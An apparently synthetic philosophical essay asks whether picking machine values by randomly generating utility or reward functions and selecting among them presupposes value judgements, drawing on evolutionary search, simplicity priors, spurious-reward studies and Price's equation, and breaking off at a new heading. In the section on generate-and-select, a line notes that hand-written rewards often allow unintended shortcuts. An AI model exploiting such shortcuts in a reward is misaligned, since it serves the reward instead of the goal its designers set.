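# Does Selecting Among Randomly Generated Functions Presuppose Values?

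## The proposal to find machine values by random generation and selection

People who build autonomous machines usually choose what the machines should aim at, either by writing the aim down or by training the machines on examples and ratings that express what they want. Another idea is to let a random process produce many candidate aims, then keep some and discard the rest. Biological evolution seems to have worked roughly like this, since random mutation and natural selection left humans caring about certain things that nobody picked in advance. If a computer could do the same, a machine might have values that no person chose. The usual objection is that someone still has to decide which candidates to keep, and that this decision is already a value judgement.

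### Values in a thin sense

A machine has values, in the sense used here, if some function scores possible outcomes and the machine's behaviour follows the scores. This thin sense of the word requires no feelings, conscience or understanding of right and wrong.

One such function is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. A higher number means that the agent with that function prefers the outcome more. Where the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it weights the numbers by their probabilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is

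EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If U(A) = 1 and U(B) = 0, an action that leads to A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to B has an expected utility of 0.7, so the agent prefers it to a coin toss between the two. A system can fit this description even if nobody wrote a utility function into it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that large language models form coherent value systems in roughly this sense, and that the coherence grows with the size of the model.

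A *reward function* gives a learning agent a number for what happens, usually at each step, and training teaches the agent to increase the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such numbers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what must be true of someone's goals for this hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright.

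In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish a reward function from a *fitness function*, the score an evolutionary algorithm uses to decide which candidates to keep and copy. The reward function drives the agent's learning during its life. The fitness function F takes the whole history *h* of that life and returns one number. The best reward function is the one that maximizes the expected value of F(*h*) over the environments the agent might encounter.

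In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. A reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so it can reward or punish thirst directly, even though the fitness function ignores thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and looked for the one whose agents reached the highest average fitness.

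### Why someone might prefer not to choose

The usual alternative is to state the values. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training, a document that describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude.

But people disagree about what such a document should contain. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that as one tries to respect the values of more people, their preferences have less in common, until they share only words like "justice" and "welfare", which are too coarse to serve as a machine's objective. It proposes negotiation between the groups concerned, not chance, as the remedy. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that where values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI is unavoidably a normative choice, which random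 generation would have to escape.

Another question is who gets to decide an AI's values. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, a survey of 1,000 people, found that respondents did not favour letting companies choose an AI's instructions unilaterally. The most popular option was an AI that thinks through many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes best for society. This is very different from drawing values at random, but it does show some support for procedures over direct choice.

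A more radical motive is distrust of human values themselves. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. On that view, a procedure that copies nobody's preferences at least has the advantage of not copying human moral failings.

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (University of Leeds, 2023), comes closest to the pure form of the proposal. Gudmunsen argues that people can correct their individual biases by comparing views with each other, but cannot correct a bias that all humans share in this way. Artificial agents with their own values could offer a view from outside. Because the values would not be the agents' own if they simply came from the designer, Gudmunsen wants the agents to evolve in simulated worlds with a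 rich environment and workable physics, without the designers deciding what the agents are like or what they pursue.

In the thesis, Gudmunsen also discusses how the designer might regain influence over the agents. Suppose a program generates 10,000 environments and 10,000 simple agents, and the designer runs only those that look likely to develop brains. That choice may undermine the agents' autonomy, so Gudmunsen recommends picking at random. This concern is about autonomy rather than value judgements, but both problems arise largely from the designer's choice.

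Other writers have made milder proposals, in which the designers know roughly what they hope to find. Wallach (2007) suggested that if evolution hardwired some human moral propensities, engineers might re-evolve them in artificial life forms. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* aims to make few ethical assumptions and proposes evolving neural networks, though it starts from data about how people typically behave. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers evolutionary selection as a way to give machines desirable values.

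Apart from moral modesty, the proposal has a practical motive, which is that good objectives are hard to write. In *Habitats*, a Google DeepMind study, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) call reward specification the bottleneck in open-ended settings, because hand-written rewards take expert work and often allow unintended shortcuts.

### How generate-and-select works

The procedure starts with a *generator*, which produces the candidate functions and gives each some probability of appearing. The generator might produce random computer programs and treat each program's output as a utility. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes drawing programs this way, with simpler programs more probable. Singh and colleagues tried every function on their list instead of drawing at random. In recent engineering work the generator is often a language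 model. *EvoNav* (2026), which searches for reward functions for robot navigation, uses one to write each candidate as a short Python program.

The next element is a *retention rule*, which is whatever determines which candidates are kept. It need not be a designer's decision. A retention rule that sorts candidates by some property they have is a *criterion*, but a retention rule can also be a lottery. *EvoNav* uses a criterion, since it scores candidates on how well they serve navigation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a case with no single judge, in which many copies of an agent are in use, their users give rewards, and the rewards determine which copies the next generation contains.

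One round of this is enough to count as generate-and-select. *Evolutionary search* repeats the process, starting each round from the survivors of the last. The program copies the survivors with random changes (mutation) or combines parts of two of them (crossover), then applies the retention rule to the new population. Repetition helps because a single batch of random functions may contain nothing that scores well, whereas small changes to a mediocre candidate may improve it.

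Bolouri and colleagues run a current version of the whole cycle. Each member of their population is a reward function together with a *policy*, the way of acting that an agent learned from that reward. In every generation they test every policy under every reward function. A reward function survives only if the policy trained on it does at least as well on it as every other policy in the population, and better than a policy that acts at random. One language model then reviews the survivors and suggests what kind of variant to try, and another writes the code, so the variation is guided rather than blind.

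One of their test environments, a card table, shows the link to the proposal clearly. An agent can draw, play, retrieve and discard cards, but there is no game to win. Whatever it learns to do there comes from a reward function that the search produced. Survival depends only on whether an agent can learn to do well by a reward, compared with the other agents around it. That rule doesn't mention any particular arrangement of cards either, but Bolouri and colleagues did write it.

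### Eight functions and three rules

A small example helps show what a retention rule does. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and a candidate function assigns each one either 1 (approved) or 0. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. We can name each one by listing its values for A, B and C in order, so 101 is the function that assigns 1 to A and C and 0 to B. Suppose the generator has produced each of the eight once.

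We can apply three retention rules to the same eight functions. The first keeps every function that approves A. The second keeps the function that approves the fewest outcomes. The third keeps two functions chosen by lot, and the table shows one possible draw.

| Function | Approves | "Approve A" | "Approve as few as possible" | Lots (one draw) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | nothing | | kept | |
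| 001 | C | | | |
| 010 | B | | | |
| 011 | B, C | | | kept |
| 100 | A | kept | | |
| 101 | A, C | kept | | |
| 110 | A, B | kept | | kept |
| 111 | A, B, C | kept | | |

The generator worked the same way in all three cases, but the survivors differ. The rule about A leaves four functions. The rule about few approvals leaves only 000, which the rule about A excludes. The lottery could leave any of 28 pairs, and each function has a one-in-four chance of surviving.

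The survivors would also steer a machine differently. A machine given 100 brings about A if it can, while one given 011 goes for B or C and avoids A. A machine given 000 or 111 has no preference, because a function that rates every outcome the same gives no reason to pick one over another. So even the rule "approve A" does not ensure that the machine will pursue A, since only one of the rule's four survivors, 100, approves A alone.

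Eight functions are too few to need evolutionary search, but they make its steps easy to trace. A search starting from 101 would make several copies and flip one randomly chosen digit in each, so the copies could only be 001, 111 or 100. The rule that favours few approvals removes 111 and keeps the others. Another flip can then produce 000, after which further rounds don't change the result. The rule "approve A" removes 001 instead, and later rounds move at random among the four functions that begin with 1. With fifty outcomes instead of three, there would be more than a thousand trillion functions, too many to list in practice, and this kind of search becomes useful.

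### The objection, premise by premise

A *value judgement* is a judgement that something is good or that one ought to prefer it. It differs from a report that something meets a standard. "The function 101 approves A" is a report, and anyone can check it against the table. "Functions that approve A are the ones worth keeping" looks like a value judgement. The objection to finding machine values by random generation turns on this difference:

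1. Keeping some functions and discarding others requires a criterion.
2. Random generation does not supply a criterion.
3. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no way of choosing is better than another without prior assumptions.
4. Choosing a criterion is a value judgement.

Therefore, the functions that remain carry values that the chooser already had.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the criterion has to come from somewhere other than the random process. Premise 3 is meant to rule out the reply that this is harmless because one criterion could be the best, just as one method of long division might be the fastest. It relies on mathematical results by David Wolpert and William Macready. English's *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* loosely summarizes them as showing that all optimizers perform equally well on average if the distribution of functions is average. If mathematics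 cannot pick the criterion, a person has to, and premise 4 describes what kind of act that is.

Each premise could be false. Premise 1 is false if someone can keep some functions and discard others without sorting them by any property, as a lottery seems to do. Premise 2 is false if the generator makes some functions so much more likely than others that its output already amounts to a selection. Premise 3 is false if the theorems don't apply to choosing between values, for example because such a choice involves nothing like averaging over all problems with equal weight. Premise 4 is false if someone can adopt a criterion without judging anything to be good or preferable, or if a criterion can arise without anyone choosing it.

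One can also grant all four premises and resist the conclusion, since the values behind a criterion may differ from the values in the functions that pass it. In the grid world of Singh and colleagues, the fitness function counts only the time steps without hunger, but a reward function that also punishes thirst can still score highest.

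## What a randomly generated function is, and how much the generator decides

Before a computer can generate a function at random, someone has to give it a set of functions to draw from and a probability for each. Different probabilities can produce very different functions. The objection's second premise, that random generation does not supply a criterion, therefore seems less obvious than it would if a random function were one that nothing had favoured.

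### The principle of indifference

There are at least two natural ways to draw one of the eight functions over the outcomes A, B and C. The first is to toss a coin for each outcome and approve it on heads, which makes all eight functions equally likely. The second is to draw the number of approved outcomes first, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, and then choose at random which outcomes to approve.

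| Functions | Probability of each, coin per outcome | Probability of each, number first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The probability of drawing a function that approves exactly one outcome is 3/8 with the first method and 1/4 with the second. The probability of drawing 000 or 111, the two functions that give a machine no preference, rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

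Both methods follow the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle applies only once someone has listed the possibilities, and there is often more than one way to list them. *Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, uses points on a plane to illustrate that the problem also arises with continuous quantities. Suppose a program picks a random point on a disc. If it treats equal areas as equally likely, the point lands closer to the centre than to the edge a quarter of the time. If it draws an angle and a distance from the centre, each uniformly, that happens half the time.

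Tossing a coin to decide between the two methods doesn't help, because that is a third generator, with a probability of 5/16 of approving exactly one outcome.

### Tables, programs and networks

Tossing a coin for each outcome fills in a table of values at random. With fifty outcomes, about 88% of the functions drawn this way mark between 20 and 30 of them as approved, and knowing a function's value for one outcome doesn't help predict its value for another. Arbital explicitly excludes this kind of function from its definition of a random utility function because nobody could optimize for a function that assigns an independent random value to every distinguishable outcome. An agent would have no pattern to exploit and would have to look up each outcome in an enormous table.

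Arbital's entry instead gives a utility function U the probability 2^−K(U). K(U), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Every additional bit halves the probability, so a function that needs ten more bits is 1,024 times less likely. Tossing fifty coins gives "approve everything" a probability of 2^−50, the same as any other function. If a twelve-bit program can compute it, weighting by program length makes it about 275 billion times more likely than that. (Such weights also change what one can expect of a search, since the no-free-lunch theorems assume equal ones.)

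The entry mentions possible amendments that would deal with programs that never finish, stop the very simplest programs from taking almost all the probability, or require that a physical agent could feasibly optimize for the function. The last amendment is a retention rule moved inside the generator.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant. This result, the invariance theorem, makes program length look objective, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the choice of machine can make any difference at all to the complexity of a particular sequence of symbols. A language could have a one-symbol command for "approve A and nothing else", and a generator that used this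 language would produce that function very often. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments that some languages are more natural than others look suspiciously like arguments for a particular *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue more generally in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that a function's simplicity depends on the encoding, and that no encoding is privileged. One of their examples is the family of curves sin(αx), which can match every pattern of plus and minus signs on suitably placed sets of points, however large the set. Yet the family seems as simple as one could be, because α is its only adjustable number.

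A third kind of generator uses neural networks. A network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds offsets, and applies a fixed curve called an activation function. If the inputs describe an outcome and the network outputs a single number, the network is a utility function, and random weights produce a random utility function.

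### What random weights favour

In 2024, Teney and colleagues studied which functions this third generator tends to produce. They drew weights and offsets uniformly from a fixed range and evaluated each untrained network on a regular grid of points. For networks with two inputs, this gives a greyscale picture of the function. They measured each function's complexity in three ways: the average frequency when it is broken down into waves, the average order when it is broken down into polynomials, and the size of the dictionary a standard compression algorithm builds for it. The three measures agreed closely.

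Networks with the popular ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero, almost always computed simple, slowly varying functions. Making the networks deeper or the weights larger had little effect. With other activations, such as sine waves or the S-shaped tanh curve, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Some other standard components mattered too:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, pushed complexity down to some of the lowest levels for every activation.
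- Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network, almost removed the effect of weight size.
- Multiplying internal values together raised complexity.
- The number of units per layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any wave frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

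"Random weights" doesn't specify a generator until someone has chosen the architecture. If the networks computed utilities, a ReLU generator would mostly produce machines that assign similar utilities to similar outcomes. A generator with sine activations and large weights would produce machines whose preferences flip after tiny changes in the outcome. An engineer might choose between the two for purely numerical reasons and still determine much about the machines' preferences.

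Networks and programs may favour some of the same functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already favours functions with short programs. Sterkenburg discusses an earlier experiment by Mingard and colleagues in which the probability of getting a function from random ReLU weights roughly followed 2^−K, with K approximated by a compression algorithm. Sterkenburg cautions that a match with one type of compression doesn't make the networks' preference a universal standard of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to accuracy on new cases. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

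### Guess and check

The generator's influence is easier to see when many functions meet the selection criterion. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks only by guessing. A program drew random weights until a network classified all the training examples correctly. On small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting weights step by step.

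Later work disputes this. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, report that Peleg and Hein repeated the guessing in 2024 with up to 32 training examples and got worse results than SGD. Guessing soon becomes impossible with more examples, so Pakman and colleagues estimated its results indirectly. They applied a sampling technique from statistical physics to networks of at least 75,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, to find how accuracy on new images varies among the networks that fit all the training images.

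With 30 images of handwritten digits to fit, the typical network of the basic design found by guessing classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% after ordinary gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, across three network designs and two image datasets.

Pakman and colleagues are interested in the comparison with gradient descent, but a comparison with a different generator is more useful for premise 2. Suppose a program generated tables by assigning a random digit to every possible image, and kept only the tables that fit the 600 training images. On new images, the remaining tables would average 10% accuracy, because there are ten digits and the criterion concerns only the training images. The typical network meets the same criterion and scores 75%, so the difference must come from the generator.

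It isn't clear which details of the networks help. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves, for a simplified type of network, that guessing gets worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. But Pakman and colleagues mostly found better results with wider networks.

### Random changes to trained weights

A generator can also start from a trained network. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a larger share of the random changes improved accuracy on a given task. Most of these changes made the model worse at other tasks. Gan and Isola's method draws many random changes, keeps the best 50 or so, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training.

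In a smaller experiment, they tested how random changes to a network's weights affected the way it continued curves. Without prior training, small changes had almost no effect. After training on several kinds of curve, the changed networks produced many different continuations, of the kinds the network had seen. After training on straight lines alone, they produced little variety. The changes were random in all three cases, but the continuations depended on what the network had already learned.

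It is unclear how much the noise itself contributes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) finds that, with strong models, leaving the weights alone, sampling varied answers and taking a majority vote can match the result. This would mean that most of the gain comes from variety and voting. But *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that keeping the 20 best of 300 random changes per model produced real improvements on new school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models. Improvements were more common where a wide region of weights produced the relevant behaviour.

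Randomly altering a trained language model would probably produce candidates that stay close to what the model absorbed from human writing. Keeping some of them may therefore not yield machine values that no person chose.

### Counting the bits

We can measure how much selection a criterion performs in bits. If the generator produces functions of the wanted kind with probability *p*, isolating them takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less selection is needed when the generator favours them. When all eight functions are equally likely, "approve A" keeps half of them and takes one bit, while keeping only 000 takes three. If the generator draws the number of approved outcomes first, 000 has a probability of 1/4 and takes only two bits.

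If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, a program that guesses until it succeeds needs 1/*p* guesses on average. Each additional bit halves *p* and so doubles the expected number of guesses. Pakman and colleagues use this to explain why guess and check succeeds. If random weights often produce simple functions, and the function that generated the data is simple, *p* is large enough for guessing to work.

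Often there is no fixed standard to meet, and the program just keeps the best of *N* candidates. Suppose *u* is the share of the generator's output that a candidate beats. For an ordinary candidate, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N*, its probability density is *N*·*u*^(*N*−1). A standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, relative entropy, is then the winner's average value of ln(*N*·*u*^(*N*−1)). Since ln *u* averages −1/*N* for the winner, this comes to

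ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For *N* = 1,000 the shift is 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. That is less than the ten bits it would take to isolate the top thousandth of the distribution, because the best of a thousand candidates falls in the top thousandth only about 63% of the time. A million candidates give about 18.5 bits. (If candidates tie for best, the shift is smaller.)

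Bits measure only the amount of selection. "Approve A" and "reject A" each take one bit, though they lead to opposite machines. A lottery among the eight functions supplies no bits on average, since every function has the same chance of being chosen.

### The Weasel program

In a well-known example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, the selection criterion alone determines the final string. *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) describes a program that starts with a random string of 28 characters and ends with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Each character is one of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The chance that a single random string matches the line is 1 in 27^28, or roughly 1 in 10^40, so singling it out takes 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits of information.

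The program uses evolutionary search, and in each round it keeps only the copy that most resembles the line. With 100 copies per round, each round contributes at most about 5.2 bits by the formula above. Reaching the line reliably from a random start therefore takes at least 26 rounds, which a computer can run quickly, while pure guessing would take about 10^40 attempts.

Repeated selection explains the program's speed. The program arrives at this particular line because its criterion compares every copy with the line itself, which is written in the code before the program runs. Dawkins warned that this makes the program misleading as a model of evolution, because natural selection has no distant target.

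People who believe premise 2 probably have the Weasel program in mind. Its generator produces every string with equal probability, so the criterion has to supply all 133 bits. If a generator that had learned English produced the target line with probability 2^−40, the criterion would only have to supply 40 bits.

### Rewards without content

In the opposite case, the criterion would contribute nothing and the result would still be far from random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this in language models trained on mathematics. Normally, the model writes several answers to a problem and a checker rewards the correct ones. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random instead. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500,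 a standard set of problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

Random rewards should favour no answer on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much the probability of a piece of text can grow in one step. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Text that the model already favours therefore has more room to grow. This model wrote out code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards, and in over 90% afterwards. Other model families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from the same training.

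Other researchers explained the gain differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced none. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.

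Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that clipping is too weak for the model to learn anything from it alone, and also found gains in other model families. They suggest that random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

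The most direct evidence about the starting model comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026). They first prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If someone swapped the checker for one that marked every wrong answer right, the possible training runs and their probabilities would stay the same. They then trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same written answers with the same random rewards. One version was from shortly before its developers began training it on more carefully chosen data, and the other was from shortly after. When the earlier version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 respectively.

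The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues trained another version on questions made of random symbols. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the symbols, but never got above 23% without the instruction.

The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run by its accuracy is itself selection, worth up to 3.6 bits. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across twelve versions of the model, so random rewards don't reliably improve anything. Where they do raise the average, the improvement must come from the model, the prompts and the training method, because the rewards have no content. A criterion without content can therefore bring out what the generator already favours, and a designer who hoped that random rewards would leave a machine without any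 particular leanings could end up strengthening the ones it had.

### Whether choosing a generator is a value judgement

Choosing a generator might seem to be only a judgement of probability. Bayesian statisticians give each hypothesis a probability, called a prior, before they look at the data. On the standard view, as Sterkenburg describes it, a prior expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification. A prior can still lead to good or bad forecasts. Someone who starts out nearly certain that it never rains will forecast poorly in a wet country. But choosing a prior doesn't require thinking that rain is good or bad.

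However, the probabilities in a generator of machine values only determine how often machines will get each set of preferences, so choosing them is a decision about what to make. They can't be right or wrong as a forecast can, because nobody is trying to find out which of the eight functions is the true one. Arbital makes a related distinction between a random utility function and the utility function of a randomly chosen agent that actually exists, since a claim about existing agents could be right or wrong.

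The decision need not express a value judgement. A programmer may toss a coin for each outcome because that takes one line of code, without any opinion about A, B or C. Another may draw the number of approved outcomes first because machines with no preferences seem safer, and that choice does express a value judgement.

The same applies to retention rules, because a designer can often get the same result by changing the generator or by adding a retention rule. Suppose the generator draws the number of approved outcomes first, so that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/12. A retention rule that keeps 000 and 111 one time in three, and everything else always, makes all eight equally common among the retained functions, as tossing a coin for each outcome would have done. If discarding two thirds of the functions without preferences (000 and 111) would be a value judgement,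 then choosing the coin-tossing generator for the same reason would be one too.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because a generator can determine much of what the objection says a criterion determines. This doesn't help the proposal much, since someone has to choose the generator too. The objection can be restated to cover both the generator and the retention rule, and it then depends on premise 4, the claim that such a choice is a value judgement.

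## Selection, criterion and value judgement

Premise 1 says that keeping some functions and discarding others requires a criterion, and premise 4 says that choosing a criterion is a value judgement. To test them, it helps to separate four things that may be present when a program keeps 100 and discards 011:

1. Some candidates stay and others go.
2. There is a retention rule, which determines which candidates stay.
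3. The retention rule contains a standard, a property that makes the difference between staying and going. This makes the rule a criterion. Nobody needs to have the standard in mind, since the holes in a sieve are enough to impose one.
4. Someone judges that it is good for a candidate to meet the standard.

According to premise 1, if some candidates stay, there is a standard. According to premise 4, if someone chose the standard, someone judges that meeting it is good. Both inferences need an argument, because each can fail.

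### Price's definition of selection

Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, credits the geneticist George Price with an equation that underlies modern theories of kin and group selection. Price also wanted a definition of selection that would fit every field, and *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995) gives examples from outside biology. When a chemist recrystallizes a substance, well-formed crystals grow and irregular ones dissolve. Teeth and pottery last longer in the ground than most other remains, so archaeologists find a disproportionate amount of them.

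Price thought that a general theory of selection needed a physical definition, one that leaves out preferences and decisions. He modelled his on Ralph Hartley's 1928 definition of information, which ignores what messages mean. In Price's definition, each member of a population has some property *x*. A process then produces a second population, in which each original member has a counterpart that may be larger, smaller or empty. Selection in relation to *x* has taken place if the amounts in the second population are non-randomly related to *x*. It follows that "random selection" isn't selection. Price remarked that a shopper who bought "Selected Eggs" would also say they weren't selected if she learned that someone had picked them at random.

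If *w* is the number of copies of each member that stay, and the members themselves don't change, the average of *x* changes by

Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*, *x*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average of *w*, and the covariance Cov(*w*, *x*) is the average of *w* times *x* minus the average of *w* times the average of *x*. It is positive when members with a high *x* tend to leave more copies.

We can apply this to the eight functions and the rule "approve A". Let *x* be the number of outcomes that a function approves, which averages 1.5 over the eight. The rule keeps four functions (*w* = 1) and removes four (*w* = 0), so *w̄* is 0.5. The products of *w* and *x* are 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the survivors and 0 for the rest, so their average is 1. The covariance is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, and dividing it by *w̄* gives a change of 0.5 in the average of *x*. This matches a direct count, since the survivors approve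 2 outcomes on average, up from 1.5.

The full equation has another term for changes that selection doesn't cause. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates it with a shopper who picks the best of three apples, whose qualities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the shopper's handling also bruises every apple by 0.05, the total rise is 0.4 from selection minus 0.05 from bruising, or 0.35. In evolutionary search, mutation contributes to this second term. If a program flips one random digit in each of the four functions that approve A, the average number of approvals falls from 2 to about 1.67. The total change over the round is then 0.5 from selection minus 0.33 from mutation, or 0.17.

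These calculations don't depend on what anyone wants. They come out the same whether a designer selects functions because they think machines ought to approve A or a bug deletes every function whose first digit is 0. With the bug, a rule still determines which functions stay, and that rule contains a standard, but nobody has judged anything to be good.

But we can't identify the standard from the equation alone. If *x* is 1 for functions that approve A and 0 for the others, the covariance is 0.25 and the change is 0.5, the same as for the number of approvals. In a similar example from Price, a prospector picks mineral samples by the visible gold in them. If silver tends to occur with gold, the samples will also be rich in silver, though the prospector never looked for it.

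Applying the equation to a single case also does not distinguish selection from luck. The lottery described earlier happened to keep 011 and 110, which approve two outcomes each, so the average number of approvals rose from 1.5 to 2, just as it did under "approve A". Over all 28 possible draws, the average change is zero. Whether selection in Price's sense took place depends on the rule that produced the survivors, and we may not be able to identify that rule from the survivors alone.

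### Five cases

The table shows which of the four things are present in five processes that people might disagree about. It has no column for keeping some candidates and removing others, because all five processes do that.

| Case | Retention rule | Standard | Judgement that meeting the standard is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lottery | the draw | none | none |
| A toy that sifts balls by size | the holes | being small | none |
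| Natural selection | differences in survival and reproduction | traits that help reproduction | none |
| A plant breeder | the breeder's choice | what the breeder is looking for | usually the breeder's |
| An engineer working for a customer | the customer's test | the customer's | perhaps the customer's |

The lottery is a counterexample to premise 1. A ticket number is a property of a sort, but it has nothing to do with the function it is assigned to. If the tickets for 100 and 011 were swapped before the draw, their results would be swapped too. Someone may have chosen a lottery because it seems fair, but that is a value judgement about procedures and doesn't favour any of the eight functions. The counterexample only holds if the designer accepts the draw, because looking at the winners and drawing again out of dislike for 011 would add a standard.

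The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a toy from one of his earlier books in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). The toy is a tube divided into levels by discs, with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. The balls inside differ in size, and each size has its own colour. If the smallest balls are green, shaking the toy leaves only green balls at the bottom. Sober would say that there is selection *of* the green balls but selection *for* smallness, because being small causes a ball to fall through. A large ball painted green would stay at the top, and a small red one would reach the bottom. Whoever made the toy chose the size of the holes, but a pile of gravel that nobody had designed would sort the balls in the same way.

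The same test distinguishes approving A from approving many outcomes, which the covariance did not. The criterion "approve A" removes the function 011, which approves two outcomes, and keeps 100, which approves only one. So there is selection for approving A, but only selection of functions that approve many outcomes. In practice, this means the survivors of a search may share traits that its designer never looked for.

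Natural selection doesn't strictly keep a subset, since offspring are new organisms, as Alfred Russel Wallace pointed out to Darwin. But lineages and gene variants persist or die out, and some traits help them persist. Darwin wrote that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation and "rejecting that which is bad". Richard Lewontin, writing in The New York Review of Books, traces this language to the plant and animal breeders whose work was Darwin's model for the idea. "Bad" here can only mean that a variation leaves fewer descendants, although the words literally describe an inspector making judgements.

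The standard in nature can also change without anyone changing it. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates this with Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose that a population of 60 males and 40 females has 120 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring and females three. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren. There is then selection for producing daughters, but it weakens as females become more common and disappears when the numbers are equal. A computer search can also have a standard that changes, and some searches have no stated objective.

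An example of the breeder is Granny, a character in Jerry Fodor's *Against Darwinism* who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have elaborate roots, but Granny is selecting for price, because price is what she has in mind. All four things are present, though the judgement may be modest. Granny may find the best-selling zinnias ugly, and her only reason for thinking it good that a plant meets her standard is that it will bring in money.

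In the last case, a customer hires an engineer to search for functions that approve C and reject A. The engineer thinks the specification is silly, so when the engineer's program keeps 001 and discards 100, it applies a standard that the engineer does not share. The engineer presumably judged the job worth taking, but that is a judgement about the job. The customer probably thinks that approving C is good, but may have copied the specification from somebody else.

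### Nagel's two kinds of value judgement

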